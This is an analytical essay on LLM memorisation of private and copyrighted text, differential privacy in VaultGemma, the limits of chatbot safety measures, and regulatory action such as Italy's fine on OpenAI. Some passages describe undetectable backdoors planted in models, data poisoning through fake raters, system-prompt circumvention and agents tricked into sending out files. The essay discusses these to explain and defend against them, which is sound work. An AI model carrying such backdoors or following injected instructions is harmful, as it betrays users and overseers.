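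An average can also hide a very bad leak. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. As a check, they tried books published after the models' training and extracted almost nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations.

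Most models had memorised little of most books. The extraction rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6 per cent across random passages from the collection. But it had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost completely. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43 per cent of *Harry Potter*, and the researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy of the whole book by starting with its first few words. The equivalent figure for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, was 0.12 per cent.

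Cooper and colleagues had expected models to memorize more text from popular books because other sources repeat it. Most private messages are more like the obscure novel in that they are seldom repeated elsewhere, which is reassuring for the average person. But some private information does recur, as in the example of the five emails, and a low average rate of memorization doesn't help a person whose address or medical history the model has stored.

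### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in 2025 as the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters. At each training step, the developers limited the influence of every example and added noise. They used batches of about 518,000 examples to reduce the effect of the noise.

The guarantee has $\varepsilon \le 2$ and a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion. But it protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people, and a sequence may contain several documents or just part of one. If a sequence appears twice, the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Google's sampling could include the same document in the training data up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. By the paper's simple calculation, seven copies at $\varepsilon = 2$ give a factor of $e^{14}$, the same as in the iOS example.

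This choice of unit also makes the condition in Theorem 1 much easier to meet. The dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 13 billion sequences, or 13 for every parameter. VaultGemma doesn't refute the claim that a model with a trillion parameters cannot protect a few billion users, because it is a thousand times smaller and protects sequences rather than users.

In practice the protection seems to work. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted continuations that differed slightly from the original. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some of their training text, although the rate fell from one generation to the next. That decline is evidence against the idea that better models must memorise more, at least when memorisation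 is measured by copying.

Privacy protection greatly reduced VaultGemma's accuracy. The model scored 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8 per cent for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. VaultGemma's developers compared its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also makes models produce more false claims. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On scientific subjects, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model older than all of these articles, did about as well as VaultGemma. Private training may not account for the whole gap, because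 Gemma 3 is also a newer design. Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma and scored 50.3 per cent, but the version tested was twice as large.

A separate experiment shows why accuracy suffers. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts in 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once per pass. At $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances in total. Differential privacy has this effect by design, since the training program cannot distinguish a rare fact from a rare secret. The thresholds probably do not carry over to larger projects, because VaultGemma learned some facts at $\varepsilon = 2$ with far more data and much bigger batches.

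These results support the paper's central claim that privacy reduces accuracy, though they do not show that a private model must be useless. The loss of accuracy was also much smaller when Ramesh and colleagues applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the share of correct claims on scientific subjects fell from 56.1 to 53.5 per cent. Such a model still retains whatever it memorised before fine-tuning, so this option is better suited to a hospital that wants to adapt an existing model to its records than to the people whose text is already in the model.

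### Secrets in other people's data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues saw a serious gap in even strict user-level privacy. The definition compares training with and without Anna's own data, but her parents may have discussed her illness in their emails. Removing her data leaves theirs in place, so a model can reveal the illness without breaching the guarantee to her. Rumours about a celebrity and trade secrets leaked by a careless employee raise the same problem. So do genetic data, as police showed when they identified the Golden State Killer without having his DNA on record. The authors called for more work on correlated differential privacy, which accounts for such connections between people's data.

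Developers often cannot apply even the ordinary definition of differential privacy to people when the text comes from the web. A privacy researcher who blogs as Ted points out that protecting individuals requires knowing which data come from whom, which is "fundamentally impossible" for a huge crawl of the open web. Ted considers differential privacy more practical for fine-tuning on sensitive data. A working group at a November 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany described the same difficulty in the seminar's report, Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues' *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*. Developers have to decide whether to protect a document, everything that belongs to one user, or a secret that several users share.

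The working group also listed leaks that do not come from memorised training data. If a company puts private records into a chatbot's instructions, they can leak into later conversations, and an attacker may get an AI agent to send out files it has permission to read. Private training does not prevent these leaks, or stop someone from using a language model to work out that an anonymous post and a LinkedIn profile belong to the same person.

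## The companies' safety measures and the call to halt deployment

By 2023 the companies behind ChatGPT, New Bing and Bard had several ways of making a chatbot behave better. El-Mhamdi and colleagues called them "alchemical fixes", after a conference talk in which the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy. Alchemists had methods that worked, but also believed that leeches cured diseases and base metals could become gold. El-Mhamdi and colleagues thought developers were similarly repairing the faults they happened to see without knowing why a repair worked or when it would fail.

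This criticism is that nobody can guarantee how the finished product will behave. It does not depend on the theorems about averages, which limit what training can achieve.

### Five measures without a guarantee

Companies rely mainly on testing. In 2023 people did most of this testing, often after a model's release. El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected that testers can try only a tiny fraction of what users will type. They cited Google's figure that 15 per cent of each day's searches are new, and concluded that people cannot check most future queries in advance. The figure alone does not prove this, since the other 85 per cent of searches repeat earlier ones. But prompts to a chatbot are usually longer than searches and vary more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful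 ones to test, even by machine.

Testers therefore have to assume that a model that behaves well on one prompt will behave well on similar ones. The paper gives examples of this assumption failing in other systems. Joachim Allgaier found in 2019 that YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. TikTok blocked the hashtag #StoptheSteal but missed #StoptheStealing.

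The authors also cited a stronger argument against relying on tests, a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. It shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that testers could find only with an exponential number of queries.

Companies have since done more testing before release. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch. Some had access for several months. This partly answers another of the paper's complaints, that testers overlook groups missing from the company's staff, but a hundred people can try only a few of the possible prompts. Lun Wang, a researcher who recently left Google DeepMind, thinks researchers are good at evaluating current models but much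 worse at evaluating the next ones, according to Gizmodo's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Warns Benchmarks Won’t Save Us*.

Repairs may not carry over to new models either. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2018, after press coverage, Google changed how its translation service handled that pronoun. In 2021 the same fault drew attention in Hungarian, which also has a single pronoun. The authors presented this as a repaired problem returning in an updated model, although Google may never have repaired it for Hungarian. They thought automated rewriting, which Google adopted in 2020, was more promising than manual repairs but hard to scale.

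Fine-tuning on a more reliable dataset changes the model itself. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accepted that it seems to reduce harm, but objected that an unexpected prompt might still turn a model into a source of disinformation. Their evidence for this was thin. They relied on a 2020 study of GPT-3 by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who tested the model before OpenAI began fine-tuning it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The study gives good reason to fine-tune such a model, but it cannot show how well fine-tuning works.

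In pre-prompting, the developer leaves the model unchanged but writes instructions, now usually called a system prompt, that the model receives before the user's message. For ChatGPT and New Bing, the instructions described a well-behaved assistant and told the model to act like it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues called this "poor engineering" because users had found ways around it. The model receives the instructions and the user's message as a single text, and only its training leads it to prioritize the instructions.

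They added that a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long conversation it might no longer receive the instructions. This objection is weaker, since a developer can have the program discard old messages and keep the instructions, though the authors worried that less skilled developers would overlook the problem.

They were more hopeful about alignment, which means teaching a model which messages people want it to produce. A model that had learned what people consider sensitive could remove sensitive passages from training data, including what parents write about a child's illness. But they knew of no reliable way to do this, and thought the biggest gap might be a large, secure collection of human judgments to learn from.

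OpenAI already trained ChatGPT on people's judgments of its answers. In an interview published by SecurityWeek, Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, described the aim as amplifying what people consider good behaviour and "de-amplifying" the bad. This training can make bad answers rarer, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining ones can be.

### Releasing early to collect feedback

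According to the Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal, some people at Google believed that the public should have new technology as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster. Some also thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for releasing ChatGPT. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the company told the court that it had put the chatbot online in November 2022 as a research preview, to collect feedback from a diverse group of users. It began selling subscriptions two months after the release.

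The argument has some merit, because millions of users will find faults that no team of testers would think to look for. The authors' own point about the number of possible prompts supports it.

But Google employees found serious faults in Bard before its public launch. One reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Members of the company's AI governance team concluded that Bard was not ready, but Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision had not been solely hers, and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards. Bloomberg reported no tests supporting the claim that Bard was safer than its rivals, and Bard could still have been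 unsafe even if the claim was true.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected instead that anyone who runs fake accounts to spread propaganda can also use them to rate a chatbot's answers, so feedback is one more kind of user data that an attacker can poison. They called the hope of repairing models through feedback "a very dangerous illusion". They gave no example of anyone corrupting a chatbot through its ratings, and a company can reduce the risk by hiring raters. However, it can do so without releasing anything, so this defence weakens the case for early release.

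Honest feedback also misses some faults. Users would not report a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted, because they would not know its trigger. And if a chatbot reveals somebody's medical history to a stranger, that person will probably never find out.

### What a missing proof means

The lack of a safety proof does not show that a system is unsafe. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared AI models to aircraft, medicines, food and cars, but nobody has mathematically proved those safe either. Regulators approve drugs after trials on a sample of patients, and sometimes learn of rare side effects only after approval. The comparison is a good argument for requiring sellers to produce strong evidence of safety before the sale, but not for requiring a mathematical proof.

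Tests can supply such evidence for some risks. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no serious failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still fail in up to 1,000 of them. That may be tolerable for wrong dates, but not for dangerous medical advice.

The estimate is also of little use for judging the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker keeps trying prompts until one works rather than choosing them at random. Drug trials do not have to account for an attacker. The authors' demand for guarantees is therefore most reasonable for poisoning and the extraction of private data, where someone is looking for weaknesses, and for rare failures that do great harm.

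If the authors are right that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure, then requiring a guarantee of both for certification would amount to a permanent ban on large models. If certifiers instead accepted statistical evidence, as drug regulators do, some models might pass, but largely because of the kind of testing that the authors considered inadequate.

### The three calls

The paper ends with requests from all eight authors to regulators, to scientists and journalists, and to developers. In his own remarks to Bloomberg, El Mhamdi criticised Google but proposed no regulation. No later statement by him on the companies' safety claims has been found.

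The authors asked regulators to presume that large AI models violate the law, for instance the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or laws against discrimination, even when critics cannot show a violation. Developers would need a certificate from a powerful and independent agency before selling a model. They proposed this because companies have the data and the experts, while civil society often has neither, and companies can make a violation harder to prove by disclosing less.

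They asked scientists and journalists to examine claims of safety and privacy more rigorously and to look for conflicts of interest. They compared the AI companies' influence on research to that of the tobacco, sugar and oil industries. They also wanted scientists to favour security research when reviewing papers, hiring colleagues and awarding grants.

The authors have interests of their own. The paper recommends the work of Tournesol, and one of them is its co-founder and president, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. Three of them, including El Mhamdi, listed an affiliation with Calicarpa, which could benefit from stricter security requirements. The conflict is much smaller than Google's, because they disclosed these affiliations on the title page and Tournesol is a non-profit, but it is still the sort of thing they asked readers to check.

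Finally, they asked developers to halt the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models in the public and private sectors. The request also covered any other high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied data from users. Taken literally, it would have applied to many systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, had asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. ChatGPT and Bard could have stayed online under the letter's terms, but not under the revised paper's, which would have allowed companies to keep training larger models. The letter was mainly about future systems, while El-Mhamdi and colleagues thought existing ones were too dangerous to sell.

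Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023) warned that a pause would favour those who already had large language models, a common objection that applies much more to the letter than to the paper. A halt to deployment would instead hit those companies hardest, because they had products to withdraw, though it would not stop them from extending their technical lead in private.

### Certified people and human judgments

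To make models safer, the authors also proposed better tools for certifying the people who supply data, ideally with a unique digital identifier for each person. An attacker could then no longer pose as a thousand users. Some existing schemes approximate such identifiers through a web of trust, in which people vouch for one another.

Certification would not stop real people from writing falsehoods or letting a campaign use their identity. It would help developers apply differential privacy to each person, but a record of who wrote what would be sensitive.

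The other proposal was to build large public datasets of human judgments about how influential AI systems should behave. Tournesol, an early attempt, asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos and say which ones more people should see. The authors hoped such judgments would help determine what a model should repeat, so that it would not simply learn from whoever publishes most.

A campaign could also poison such a dataset by enrolling false volunteers, so this proposal depends on the first. Judgments about videos would also need considerable adaptation before they could be used to guide a chatbot's answers to medical questions.

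### What regulators did

No general moratorium followed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supported the open letter, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that whether there had been a pause was "up for debate", because some people read new Chinese rules as a ban on large language models. He did not know whether the letter had influenced the rules. Chinese companies nevertheless began opening their chatbots to the public in August 2023.

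Italy came closest to halting deployment. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after agreeing to several changes.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Among other things, the Garante held that OpenAI had not proved it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data.

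The GDPR already places part of the burden of proof on companies, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted, by requiring them to be able to demonstrate that they comply. But the Garante asked for that demonstration only after ChatGPT was in wide use, whereas the researchers wanted developers to provide it before selling anything.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the EU country where a company is based leads cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court ruled that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland then. The Garante has since removed its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), from its website, though it describes the removal as temporary.

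The charges themselves remain open and will presumably go to the Irish regulator, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Critics say that this regulator is slow. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that in January 2025 an EU court found the regulator had unlawfully refused to investigate a 2018 complaint about Meta. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

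The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, moved somewhat closer to the authors' position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Some developers held that a trained model contains no personal data, which would put it outside the GDPR. The Board replied that regulators must decide this case by case, and that a model falls outside the GDPR only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. If a developer's documents do not show effective measures, a regulator may find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

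This puts the burden of proof on a developer who claims that a model is anonymous. But the Board accepted that a company's "legitimate interest" can justify training on personal data under certain conditions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make this justification clearer.

### Safety cases and audits

OpenAI has since voluntarily accepted part of the burden of proof. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the company's use of safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Its developers therefore have to argue for safety in advance, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted, although a safety case can rest on tests and monitoring without a mathematical guarantee.

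The main difference is who decides whether the argument is good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If OpenAI judges its safety cases in the same way, it both profits from a release and decides whether the evidence for it is sufficient. The authors wanted an independent agency to make that decision.

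OpenAI also concentrates on other dangers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match Californian and EU rules, lists risks that include cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. A model could pose little risk in these areas and still reproduce someone's private messages. According to the framework, the company's risk assessments also draw on monitoring after release, so it still learns about some risks from the public's use of its products.

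Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, will make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own safety claims. But a company can still release a model months before its next audit, and the law does not presume that a model is illegal without an auditor's approval.

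How much auditors can establish will also depend on what they are allowed to see. If they can only send prompts to a finished model, they could miss a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described. They would have a better chance of finding signs of poisoning if they could also inspect the training data and the records of how the company filtered it.
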